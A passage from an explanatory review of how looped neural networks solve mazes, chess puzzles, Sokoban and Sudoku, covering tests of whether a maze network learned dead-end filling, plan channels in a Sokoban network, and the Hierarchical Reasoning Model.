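The progressive loss hardly changed the number of iterations needed on mazes, unlike on prefix sums. A comparable network trained with the ordinary loss took 23.5 iterations. The progressive loss had a very small weight in the maze training, so it favored finishing early far less than it did on prefix sums.

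More pressure to solve mazes quickly may even do harm. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalized slow solutions directly by giving later iterations more weight in the loss. These networks solved over 99% of their training mazes and 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes, but no 59 × 59 mazes.

### Filling in dead ends

A closer look at the readouts suggests what the network might be doing. Over 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze, the readouts of a network with Bansal and colleagues' design change in a pattern that fits these rules:

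1. Find the dead ends, which are open cells with walls on three of their four sides. Label them negative, meaning off the route, and label the two endpoints positive.
2. At each iteration, spread both kinds of label along the corridors.
3. At a junction, wait until every branch but one has a label. If all of those labels are negative, label the junction negative. If one is positive, label it positive. Then carry the label into the remaining branch.

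This is a version of dead-end filling, a standard way to solve mazes. In its plainest form, the method repeatedly closes any open cell that has only one open neighbour, unless that cell is an endpoint. It never marks cells as part of the route, which is simply the set of cells left open at the end.

The following maze has one junction, J. The start is A and the goal is G. One branch leads from the start through B to the junction, another leads from the junction through C, D, E and F to the goal, and the third leads through X and Y to a dead end at Z. Suppose that labels spread by one cell per iteration. A plus sign means on the route, a minus sign means off it, and a question mark means undecided:

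| Iteration | A B | J | C D E F G | X Y Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + ? | ? | ? ? ? ? + | ? ? − |
| 2 | + + | ? | ? ? ? + + | ? − − |
| 3 | + + | ? | ? ? + + + | − − − |
| 4 | + + | + | ? + + + + | − − − |
| 5 | + + | + | + + + + + | − − − |

At iteration 1, only the endpoints and the dead end have labels. By iteration 2, the positive label from the start has reached B, next to the junction, but it can't continue at iteration 3 because two of the junction's three branches are still undecided. During iteration 3, the negative label reaches X and rules out that branch. At iteration 4, the junction has one positive branch and one negative branch, so the route must continue through C. At iteration 5, the positive labels from the two endpoints meet, solving the maze.

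The plain method would close Z, Y and X in the first three iterations and then stop. The eight cells left open form the same route, so the plain method finishes two iterations sooner in this example.

The two versions also differ in how they treat undecided cells. The plain method leaves a false branch open until it has filled the whole branch, so a readout could show a false route next to the real one. The 2021 picture shows roughly this at iteration 4. But that network had neither recall nor the progressive loss, and it may have used a different method from the later networks.

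### Why this works in a maze without loops

In such a maze, every cell off the route belongs to a side branch, and every side branch has at least one dead end. Closing that dead end either exposes a new one or uses up the branch. The process can't get stuck, because any side branch that still has open cells includes a cell with only one open neighbour, so the side branches at every junction are eventually closed.

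The task asks for the shortest route, but each maze has only one route, so the method does not need to measure distances or compare alternatives. A loop would have no dead end where filling could begin. Knutson and colleagues later used mazes with loops, and mazes with unusual starting positions, to test whether the network really follows the rule.

The endpoints need an exception because an endpoint can look exactly like a dead end. Knutson and colleagues point out that the start always has just one open neighbour in the original dataset. Without the exception, filling would begin at A in the example, continue to B, and erase the whole route. The network therefore has to use the colours of the endpoint squares as well as the shape of the walls.

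The version with positive labels needs an additional rule that once two branches at a junction are positive, every other branch there must be negative, because a route enters by one branch and leaves by another. Suppose the dead-end branch in the example were 20 cells long. Positive labels would reach the junction from both the start and the goal while that branch was still undecided, and rule 3 alone would wrongly send a positive label into the dead end.

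In all these cases, a corridor cell other than the endpoints is on the route exactly when one endpoint lies on each side of it. A network could therefore track only whether each branch contains an odd or even number of endpoints. A branch with no endpoints passes on 0, a branch with one passes on 1, and a junction adds the values it receives modulo two. In the modified example, the junction receives 1 from the start's branch and 1 from the goal's branch, which add to 0, so the third branch is off the route.

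This is the prefix-sum calculation on a branching structure, with frontiers that start at every tip and move inwards. The readouts don't establish that the network counts this way, but the rule shows that the two tasks are more closely related than they look.

### Comparing the steps themselves

The readout pattern comes from one network on one maze, and a person judged by eye which rules fit it. A stronger test would run dead-end filling on the same mazes and compare its partial solutions with the network's. If the network follows this algorithm, the cells it has ruled out after each iteration should be the ones the algorithm has closed by the corresponding step. One iteration may close several cells, so the comparison has to allow for a difference in speed.

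Knutson and colleagues distinguish this from a weaker kind of agreement, in which only the final answers match. They say a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*, gives "some evidence" of the stronger kind for Bansal and colleagues' network. They don't describe the paper's method or report its numbers, so it isn't clear how many mazes the evidence covers or how closely the steps match.

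### Which parts of the state stop changing first?

Esteves and colleagues looked at the hidden state instead of the readout. Their network, NeuralSolver, repeats a convolutional LSTM, a unit with gates that control what it keeps and what it overwrites. It uses recall but no progressive loss. In one of their maze tasks, the network only has to choose the agent's next move (up, down, left or right), so it outputs four probabilities for the whole image instead of drawing the route.

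Those four numbers contain almost no information about the rest of the maze. Esteves and colleagues therefore compared the state at each position with its state after the last iteration. They coloured a position white once the difference had disappeared and dark blue where it was still large. The resulting map shows which parts of the network's state have settled.

The white area starts at the dead ends and spreads along the corridors. Esteves and colleagues describe this as a parallel algorithm. In one maze 35 pixels wide, the only visible differences left at iteration 90 trace the route between the agent and the goal.

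The order alone is weak evidence of which method the network uses, because many sensible methods would settle the dead ends first. A method can rule out a cell at the tip of a dead end from its immediate surroundings, but it needs information from distant parts of the maze to confirm a cell on the route. Similarly, many methods would settle the early bits of a prefix sum first. However, the maps are evidence against a simple search outwards from the agent, which would leave distant dead ends untouched until it reached them.

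The route appears even though this network's training answers contained only the next move. Training did not require the network to process the dead ends or settle the whole route, and its loss did not reward early answers.

The map and the output are connected. In a smaller maze, the four probabilities did not clearly favor any move until iteration 10, when the state near the agent settled and the network assigned a high probability to moving down. In a maze 61 pixels wide, the network chose the next move without finding the complete route. This is consistent with dead-end filling, which determines the next move once every other exit from the agent's position is closed, even if the far end of the maze is still unresolved.

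These maps can only be drawn after the run is over, because they require the final state. They also show when a position stops changing but not what it has stored, so a white cell could mean "off the route" or something else. But the network's accuracy on larger mazes suggests that its procedure is reusable. Esteves and colleagues trained it on images 7 to 15 pixels wide, and the networks from all ten training runs gave the right move in every test maze 129 pixels wide.

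### A model whose whole path appears at once

Readable intermediate images don't always show the solution growing. *TACIT* (Medeiros, 2026) trains a transformer to turn a picture of an unsolved maze into a picture of the same maze with its route in red. The model applies the same network repeatedly, but carries only the image from one step to the next. The network also receives a number t, which runs from 0 at the unsolved maze to 1 at the solved one.

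The method is flow matching, which teaches a network to move gradually from one image to another. If x₀ is the unsolved maze and x₁ is the solved one, the training image at time t is a blend of the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The network learns to predict the full change, x₁ − x₀, from this blend. To solve a new maze, it starts from x₀ and repeatedly adds a small fraction of the change it predicts.

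Medeiros followed 20 mazes through 50 such steps and measured how much of the correct route had appeared. None had appeared by t = 0.68, but 25% had by t = 0.70 and 99.6% by t = 0.72. The beginning, middle and end of the route appeared together in all 20 mazes, always at t = 0.70. Medeiros compares this to a "eureka" moment after a long period of hidden work, and concludes that the model arrives at the solution as a whole instead of building it in sequence.

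The training formula could explain this more simply. Every route pixel is white in the problem and red in the solution, so in the blend they all turn red at the same rate. Their green and blue values fall steadily from 1 to 0 and reach 0.3 at t = 0.70. If a pixel counts as red only when those values are below about 0.3, a model that imitates the blend will show the whole route at about t = 0.70 in every maze, however it found the route.

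Two of Medeiros's other observations support this explanation. A faint pink appears along the whole route before t = 0.3, so the early steps do contribute. Five steps also work almost as well as 100, with an average overlap between the predicted and correct routes of 0.969 compared with 0.973. The network probably finds most of the solution during its first pass, when attention lets every part of the image exchange information with every other part. The later steps mostly add more of the same change.

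TACIT's training specifies what every intermediate image should look like, so the sudden appearance of the route in those images is not evidence against dead-end filling in looped convolutional networks. The 2021 maze network was trained without specified intermediate outputs. The two candidate routes it shows at iteration 4 therefore reveal more about its method than TACIT's much cleaner images reveal about how TACIT solves a maze.

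## Has the maze network learned dead-end filling?

Dead-end filling solves a maze by closing off dead ends until only the route remains. If the network uses this algorithm, it should solve the same mazes as the algorithm and make the same errors on the mazes the algorithm gets wrong. Its intermediate states should also show the same cells closing in the same order.

Correct answers are weak evidence of which method the network uses, because most of the mazes discussed so far have only one route, and every sound method will find it. Errors are more informative, because some methods fail where others succeed. Breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start one step at a time, finds the shortest route even in a maze with loops, but dead-end filling does not.

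Knutson and colleagues used this difference to test DT-Net, their name for the best maze network that Bansal and colleagues had trained. DT-Net uses recall and the progressive loss. They also tested PI-Net, which Anil and colleagues published in 2022. Both networks have about 780,000 weights and were trained only on 9 × 9 mazes. Knutson and colleagues define "learning an algorithm" as learning a correct and interpretable procedure that also works on harder problems.

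### Loops and unusual starts

Knutson and colleagues add loops with a setting called percolation. The generator first builds a maze without loops, then opens each remaining wall with probability p. A 9 × 9 maze is a 5 × 5 grid of points with passages between some neighbours. Of the 40 possible passages, a loop-free maze uses 24, leaving 16 walls that could open. Each opening creates a loop, so p = 0.2 adds about three loops on average.

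They also moved the start, which is always a dead end in the original data. In the new mazes, the start can be any point except the goal and the points next to it, so it may lie in the middle of a corridor or at a junction.

The small maze from the previous section shows what dead-end filling does in each case. Its route runs from A through B, the junction J, and C, D, E and F to the goal G, with a side branch X, Y, Z:

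| Change to the maze | Correct answer | Cells that dead-end filling leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | A B J C D E F G | The same |
| Start moves from A to B | B J C D E F G | The same |
| Side branch ends in a loop | A B J C D E F G | The route, the side branch and its loop |
| A longer second corridor joins C to F | A B J C D E F G | The route and the second corridor |

When the start moves to B, cell A becomes an ordinary dead end and the algorithm closes it in the first step. The number of exits from the start doesn't matter, because closing a dead end never removes part of the route. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) relies on this property when it uses dead-end filling as a reference order for a different type of model.

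Dead-end filling always fails on mazes with loops, because it can never remove a cell from a loop. Its accuracy equals the share of mazes without loops. For 9 × 9 mazes this share is (1 − p)¹⁶, or 85% at p = 0.01 and 19% at p = 0.1. A network that follows the algorithm should lose accuracy at the same rate as p increases.

### The network makes the algorithm's mistakes

DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as soon as the mazes contained loops. Running it beyond 30 iterations didn't help, because its output no longer changed. Dead-end filling also stops once no dead ends remain. Knutson and colleagues looked at the wrong answers and found the loops still marked as part of the route.

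They then implemented dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values. The two outputs agreed on 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both got wrong, and differed on about 1,700.

The overall figure includes loop-free mazes, where agreement shows only that the network found the route. Even if half of the mazes had no loops and every disagreement fell in the other half, the network would still have matched the algorithm on 97.6% of the looped mazes. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, because there are many ways to get a maze wrong and the algorithm produces only one of them.

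The looped mazes also help rule out a similar method, which marks every cell on some path from start to goal that never visits a cell twice. This method would keep both corridors between C and F, as dead-end filling does. But it would leave out a loop at the end of a side branch, because a path can't enter that branch and return without repeating cells. Many mazes with random extra openings should contain such a loop, so a network using this method would be unlikely to match dead-end filling so often.

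DT-Net's training mazes had no loops. Dead-end filling still predicted what the network would do on mazes with loops, including its mistakes. This is much better evidence that the network learned dead-end filling than its success on larger mazes, which many other methods would also explain.

### Starts with more than one exit

Mazes with unusual starts give the opposite result. On 9 × 9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% when the start could have several neighbours. These mazes had no loops, so dead-end filling would have solved them all. With samples of 100 mazes, a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

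The 72% accuracy probably understates the problem, because the start in the new mazes can still be a dead end by chance. If a fifth of the starts were dead ends and DT-Net solved all those mazes, its accuracy on the others would be only 65%. Knutson and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the number of exits increased.

The errors often occurred at the start or next to it. Some answers were wrong by only one or two pixels, while others lacked large parts of the route. The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew. If the network had trouble following corridors or junctions in general, larger mazes would offer more chances to fail. The steady rate suggests that the trouble begins at the start, since a maze of any size has only one.

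This may also explain why DT-Net matches the algorithm on mazes with loops but not on mazes with unusual starts. Each of its filters covers a small patch of the maze. Most patches of a large loop look like patches from training mazes, with the usual corridors, bends and junctions, so the network can apply its usual rule to each. A start with two or three exits is a local pattern that never occurred in training, so training did not determine how the network should treat it.

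For example, DT-Net could have learned to mark whatever lies next to the start as part of the route. This is always right when the start has only one exit, but with the start at B, it would wrongly mark A. This shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because it adds cells to the answer and some of DT-Net's answers are missing cells.

A simple follow-up would be to take mazes where the start has several exits but the goal has only one, and swap the colours of the start and goal. The correct route would stay the same, but the start would now be a dead end, as in training. If DT-Net then solved the mazes it had failed before, this would confirm that the fault lies in how it treats the start.

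Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has "partially" learned an algorithm. The agreement test supports dead-end filling only for mazes that start at a dead end, and they limit their claim to those mazes.

### PI-Net is close but rarely exact

PI-Net is an implicit network, which means that a numerical solver searches for a fixed point of the block and the answer comes from that point. It doesn't run for a chosen number of iterations. During training, half of each batch started from random states and the other half from zeros, to make the answer independent of the starting state.

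PI-Net was less reliable than DT-Net on large mazes. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on small mazes but declined beyond 59 × 59, and 3,000 iterations gave the same results as 1,000. Accuracy also depended heavily on the solver's settings. With the setting that Anil and colleagues appear to have used, PI-Net failed on every 49 × 49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues gave the solver much more memory.

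PI-Net's agreement with dead-end filling was low, but an answer counted as different if even one pixel differed. Most of its answers looked much like the algorithm's. On large mazes and mazes with many loops, PI-Net tended to keep the loops but drop some stretches of corridor. Knutson and colleagues think it has learned a rougher approximation of dead-end filling.

But PI-Net did better with unusual starts, falling only from 100% to 94% on 9 × 9 mazes. It therefore matches dead-end filling more closely than the other network on mazes with unusual starts, though less closely on mazes with loops. A single agreement score can't show which network is closer to the algorithm in general, because the result depends on which mazes the test includes.

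### Why matching answers is not enough

Different procedures can produce the same final answers. One program might close dead ends one at a time, finishing each side branch before starting the next. Another might close all current dead ends at once. A third might find the cells to keep by an entirely different calculation. Comparing their final answers can't distinguish these programs, even if the answers match on millions of mazes.

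Knutson and colleagues therefore say only that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling. Researchers could compare the steps by automatically checking the order in which cells close on thousands of mazes, since this order doesn't depend on the network's speed. In a side branch without loops, dead-end filling must close cells in order from the tip back to the main route. A network that first found the route and then erased everything else might produce the same final picture, but its side branches would not have to disappear from the tip inwards.

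The readouts from the 33 × 33 maze in the previous section show roughly the right order, but they come from a different network. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a research note from the AI safety organisation FAR AI, uses a newly trained network with Bansal and colleagues' design, while Knutson and colleagues tested the original. Separate training runs can produce networks that behave differently, so readouts from one network don't establish what the other does at each step.

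The looped mazes also expose a problem with the FAR AI note's labelling rules from the previous section. Where a loop meets the route, two branches would stay undecided forever because each one's label depends on the other's. The rules therefore match DT-Net's output only if the network displays undecided cells as part of the route, an assumption that plain dead-end filling doesn't need.

However, plain dead-end filling can't explain how Bansal and colleagues' networks with recall recovered after their state was swapped for one from another maze. It closes cells permanently, so cells closed in the other maze might block the correct route. If these networks use dead-end filling, they must be able to reopen cells, perhaps by repeatedly checking the nearby walls and current labels.

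Studying the network's internal mechanism could settle such questions more directly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque et al. (2026) identified the channels that store a network's plans in the box-pushing game Sokoban and the filters that extend those plans. Negative values at obstacles travel backwards along a plan and erase its last few steps, so another plan can emerge. A similar analysis of DT-Net would show whether it has a filter that passes an "off the route" signal from a dead end to the next cell, and what that filter does at the start.

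### Retraining on mazes with loops

Repeated local filters can, in principle, handle mazes with loops. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) builds classical search algorithms, including breadth-first search, into neural networks for grid mazes. DT-Net's failure on mazes with loops may therefore come from its training data.

To find out, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with different percolation values. One had DT-Net's design. Another, IT-Net, was a simpler implicit network that they used because PI-Net's code was hard to adapt for training. For comparison, they trained FF-Net, an ordinary convolutional network with 30 separate layers. Each dataset had 100,000 mazes, with a tenth held back for validation. They tried many training settings and kept the networks that performed best.

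The percolation values sound small, but the number of walls makes loops quite common. From the way the generator works, one can calculate the share of mazes with at least one loop:

| Percolation | 9 × 9 mazes with a loop | 29 × 29 mazes with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

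Raising the training percolation from 0 to 0.01 caused a surprisingly large jump in accuracy across all the test mazes, especially for DT-Net. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the network may have switched to a different class of algorithms that can handle loops. Most of the test mazes had loops, so part of the improvement came from training on mazes that resembled them more closely.

In exchange, the networks performed worse on larger mazes. DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly when its training mazes had no loops, but it handled larger mazes less well as the training percolation rose. Accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes, and Knutson and colleagues found no clear rule for which combinations of size and percolation the networks could solve. That pattern is typical of ordinary neural networks. A network that had learned breadth-first search should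 solve mazes of any size if it ran for long enough.

Some of the decline on larger mazes may come from loops rather than size. At a percolation of 0.01, a 29 × 29 maze is almost six times as likely to contain a loop as a 9 × 9 maze, and often contains several. Only the loop-free test mazes isolate the effect of size.

A maze with loops can also have several equally short routes. The test accepts any of them, but training that treats only one as correct penalizes the network for drawing another. However, *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports that, for other iterative models trained on 1,000 fixed mazes, supervision with a broader set of shortest paths does not steadily improve accuracy.

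The retrained networks' answers were also harder to match to any known method. DT-Net's original errors had a clear pattern, but the new ones were less consistent. IT-Net sometimes drew a single complete path through a maze with loops, which dead-end filling cannot do. One such path was as short as the reference solution but took a different route, and another was valid but longer than necessary.

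DT-Net and IT-Net performed about equally well overall, despite their different designs and training methods. Knutson and colleagues take this as a sign that the variety of the training data matters more than the choice of network. But they varied only the loops in the training mazes, not the number of exits from the start. Training on starts with several exits would show whether DT-Net can learn to handle them and still solve larger mazes.

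### A wrong goal or a simple rule?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that agrees with the intended one during training, then competently pursues the learned goal in situations where the two differ. AI safety researchers worry about this because a capable system with the wrong goal may do more harm than one that breaks down. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes this concern for systems that pursue goals through internal reasoning and may acquire goals other than those their training rewards.

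The maze task is meant to teach the network to find the shortest route, but the network could instead have learned to keep every cell that isn't part of a dead-end branch. The two goals give the same answer on every training maze but different answers on mazes with loops. DT-Net still removes the dead ends in looped mazes, so it achieves the second goal but not the first.

The FAR AI note partly supports talking about goals. It calls a network that fills dead ends "technically a learned optimizer" because the network can connect any two endpoints, but adds that the range of goals is very limited, which makes the network a poor model for more capable systems.

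Knutson and colleagues also raise the possibility that the network learned the simplest algorithm that fits its training data. This explains the loops without assuming that the network has a goal. The training mazes never require a choice between routes, so breadth-first search would be no more accurate on them than dead-end filling. It would also be more complicated, because it must keep track of distances or directions to recover the shortest route, while dead-end filling tracks only which cells are still open.

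These explanations are compatible, because a preference for simple rules could cause a network to learn the wrong goal. But the results with unusual starts fit the simple-rule explanation better. A network that competently pursued the goal of removing dead ends would still succeed from these starts, as dead-end filling does, but DT-Net loses some of its ability. A rule only as general as the training data required would explain both failures, because that data included no loops or starts with several exits.

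Knutson and colleagues don't measure simplicity, so their experiments don't show that dead-end filling is the simplest rule this network could have learned. The simple-rule explanation also doesn't easily explain the retrained networks. If training reliably found the simplest suitable algorithm, the networks retrained on mazes with loops should have learned something like breadth-first search, but no recognizable algorithm appeared.

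### Teaching the steps directly

Another approach is to show the network which steps to take. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* (ICLR 2026) tests this on mazes. Its recurrent convolutional networks learned search strategies based on classical algorithms through intermediate supervision, which provides training targets for the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Other networks received only the usual end-to-end training.

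The networks reproduced the search strategies at test time, so their iterations were readable by design. But they did worse than the end-to-end networks on every test of generalization. On mazes with a different topology (pattern of connections), performance collapsed for all the strategies. The study concludes that explicit guidance did not teach transferable principles, and that forcing a network to produce interpretable steps may make it less flexible.

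This result complicates the case for comparing steps, because a network can match an algorithm's intermediate states on familiar mazes and still fail elsewhere. Matching those states is still better evidence than matching the algorithm's answers, but the comparison would need to include looped mazes and unusual starts, where a network that only imitates the steps is more likely to depart from the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues' prefix-sum experiments also complicate the case, since models that had to work from left to right failed on tasks that some freely trained models learned.

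Work on other iterative models gives more support to training signals before the final iteration. *Deep Improvement Supervision* (2025) gives a small recursive model a target at each supervision step and reports easier training and better generalization. The targets come from discrete diffusion, a method that gradually restores a corrupted answer. Truong, Chang and colleagues argue in *Designing Training Objectives for Iterative Reasoning Agents* that scoring only the final iteration is a poor way to train models that reason in steps.

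The type of guidance may explain the difference. The ICLR networks had to follow a particular search procedure, while targets from discrete diffusion require the answer to improve without specifying how. The progressive loss used to train DT-Net leaves even more freedom, because it never specifies a partial solution. DT-Net therefore came to resemble dead-end filling without being trained to follow that algorithm.

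## What do the iterations show on chess and other puzzles with no simple solution method?

Prefix sums and mazes have short, well-known solution methods, so a researcher can say what a half-finished answer should look like. Chess has no simple rule for finding the best move, and strong programs instead search through many continuations and evaluate the resulting positions. Looped networks still produce readable iterations on chess puzzles, but it is much harder to tell what they mean.

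### One move in 64 squares

In Schwarzschild and colleagues' example, Black is to move. For each of the 64 squares, the network outputs its confidence that the square is the start or end of the best move. After iteration 1 the confidence is equal on every square, and it looks the same through iteration 14. At iteration 15 several squares stand out, consistent with moving the rook on d8 to any of several squares or moving the queen from e5 to h2 to give check. In later iterations the confidence settles first on the rook and then on its destination.

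The long blank stretch probably occurs because the early states hold information in a form that the output head can't read. These networks were trained with 20 to 24 iterations, and the loss was computed only on the last one, so nothing in training favoured a readable answer at iteration 5. The limited reach of the filters can't explain the stretch, because information can travel eight places by the end of the first iteration, as on prefix sums, and no two squares on a chessboard are more than seven apart.

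The 100,000 test puzzles were all rated above the training limit of 1,385. A move counted as correct only if the two squares with the highest confidence were the right ones. Extra iterations helped, but the gains were modest compared with those on prefix sums and mazes.

Bansal and colleagues later trained chess networks with a budget of 30 iterations. They sorted the puzzles by rating, trained on the easiest 600,000 and tested on the next 100,000:

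| Network | Best accuracy | Iteration |
|---|---|---|
| No recall, ordinary loss | 78.8% | 32 |
| No recall, progressive loss | 82.3% | 43 |
| Recall, ordinary loss | 82.1% | 29 |
| Recall, progressive loss | 82.7% | 57 |
| Untied | 61.2% | – |

Recall and the progressive loss together add about four percentage points, and either one alone gives most of that gain. The combination matters more in long runs, because the other looped networks became much less accurate after about 70 iterations. On the hardest puzzles, even the best networks seemed to reach a ceiling. The averages exclude about half of the chess networks, which never reached 99% accuracy on their training puzzles.

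The networks that did reach it solved only about 94% of new puzzles from the same range of ratings. On prefix sums and mazes, the networks with recall did almost equally well on old and new problems. A network running a correct algorithm should do as well on new puzzles as on old ones. The chess networks therefore probably rely in part on memorized positions or on patterns that don't always hold.

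### Why growing confidence is weaker evidence here

A maze readout can be checked cell by cell against dead-end filling, but chess has no simple algorithm to check against. The readouts would look the same whether the candidate moves at iteration 15 were options in a search or moves that resemble good ones from training, with later iterations only sharpening the preference.

The output format makes the problem worse because it can show only a move by the side to play. Even if the network searched, the readouts would leave out the opponent's replies and the positions after them, which make up most of a search.

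It is also unclear which puzzles should need more iterations. The ratings reflect how often people fail, which may depend on how unnatural the winning move looks rather than how many steps it takes to find.

Sudoku allows a more direct measure. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) estimates the longest chain of deductions in each puzzle in which every deduction depends on the one before, which the chess studies do not measure. The study used a different kind of iterative network, whose activity settles over repeated sweeps. This network needed more sweeps to solve puzzles with longer chains, with a correlation of 0.85 between sweeps and chain length. We would expect this if the network made the deductions one after another, although longer chains may also make puzzles harder in other ways.

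### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

Sokoban gives researchers more to check. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. No simple method solves every level, but researchers can record where a network pushes each box and then test whether its earlier states already encoded those pushes.

The network in this study is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs its three convolutional LSTM layers three times before each move. Each pass through all three layers is one iteration, and the state carries over from move to move. The network learned through reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, a small penalty for every move, and no example solutions.

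FAR AI, which had earlier studied the maze network, trained its own copy of the Sokoban network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave this copy extra time by repeatedly showing it the opening position without carrying out its moves. Each of these "thinking steps" adds three iterations. Six of them raised the success rate by 4.7%, with the largest gains on levels that have long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early without that time.

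Without extra thinking steps, the network sometimes started a level by moving the player in a circle, touching no boxes and incurring the penalty for each move. The circles apparently gave it time to compute. Six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of them. In another test, the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of thinking steps, and in at least 60% of levels the network then made the same moves as it had after the circle for 30 steps or more.

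### Finding the plan and changing it

The DRC's output contains only the next move, so its readouts can't show a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in the hidden state of a similar DRC. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at that square. Probes that used the raw board instead did far worse, so the network itself had computed most of this information.

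When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the iterations, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. Some routes changed when they turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel search from both ends. They chose these examples by eye, but they also measured the predictions' accuracy in 1,000 games and found that it rose over 15 extra iterations.

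To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. At the squares along it, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the hidden state, and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the direction needed. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route when they changed its third layer:

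| Route changed | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the move accordingly in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked, because the network often did not make pushes that would have got a box stuck. Changing the player's planned direction worked only 7% of the time, so the plan that controls behaviour on these levels seems to be mainly for the boxes.

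### How the filters build a plan

In the later work on path channels, Taufeeque et al. could read the plan without probes. The hidden state has 96 channels, each with one value per square, and 59 of them store parts of a path. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value at a square means a box there will be pushed right.

They then worked out from the weights how a plan grows:

1. Filters that read the board start short path segments next to boxes and targets.
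2. Other filters extend each segment to the next square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Separate, weaker filters make turns, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.
3. Negative values at walls and other obstacles stop a segment and can erase its last few steps.
4. If two routes for the same box compete, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other.

Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers removed the filters through which competing routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

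The account also led to a fix for the network's failures on larger boards. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Taufeeque et al. had adapted it to larger ones, but it failed on simple zigzag levels of 16 × 16 or more, however many thinking steps it had. Strengthening the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4 kept long paths from fading, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level.

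Reading the channels directly also showed that the earlier probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan, so changing the state along a probe's direction was less precise. Changing the player's path worked in 53% of cases through its channels, compared with 21% through the probes.

Whether the network searches depends partly on the definition. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. It found no stored value for each plan, and the benefit of thinking time did not track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The path channels hold competing routes at the same time and include a mechanism for choosing between them, but their values don't measure route length. The network usually chooses short routes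 because they connect a box to a target first, so the choice depends more on speed than on a comparison of outcomes.

The evidence is still much stronger than for chess, because researchers have located the plan, changed it and found filters that extend it. Taufeeque et al. found the same kinds of filters in four other training runs.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, trained a looped model with 27 million weights on only 1,000 examples of a puzzle such as Sudoku. The model, HRM, has a low-level state that updates several times for each update of a high-level state. Each low-level update receives the problem again, which is a form of recall. The output head reads only the high-level state. A full round of these updates is called a segment, and the model usually runs for up to 16 segments.

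Wang and colleagues saw signs of search in the model's intermediate Sudoku and maze outputs, and they say it is strong on tasks that need "extensive search and backtracking". But readable outputs are less surprising here than in the 2021 networks, because the training loss compares every segment's output with the complete solution. Getting some cells right therefore lowers the loss even in the first segment.

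In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026), Miyanishi and Morimura decoded early states of HRM and its smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Maze answers changed early in the run, which leaves few steps in which a search could appear, while Sudoku answers improved over more steps. The decoded grids could be hard to interpret. In one early Sudoku example from TRM, the low-level state decoded to whole rows of 5s, then later in the same step to varied digits with some repeats. Miyanishi and Morimura treat such grids as a check on their other results, not as evidence of how the model works.

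### Does it reason or guess?

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) present the strongest challenge to the search interpretation. They found that HRM's average error on hard Sudokus falls smoothly from segment to segment, but the error on a single puzzle usually drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then suddenly falls to zero or never does. The average is smooth because the sudden drops happen at different times for different puzzles.

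During the level stretch, the state often stays close to a false fixed point, where the model settles on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu examined one such case by counting the surplus digits in every row, column and box. A row with three 5s, for example, adds two to the count. The count was slightly lower at the false fixed point than in the grids around it, so the state had to pass through grids with slightly higher counts to reach the true solution. They caution that this doesn't show that the model works by minimizing conflicts.

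HRM could also fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles like this one, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed these failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

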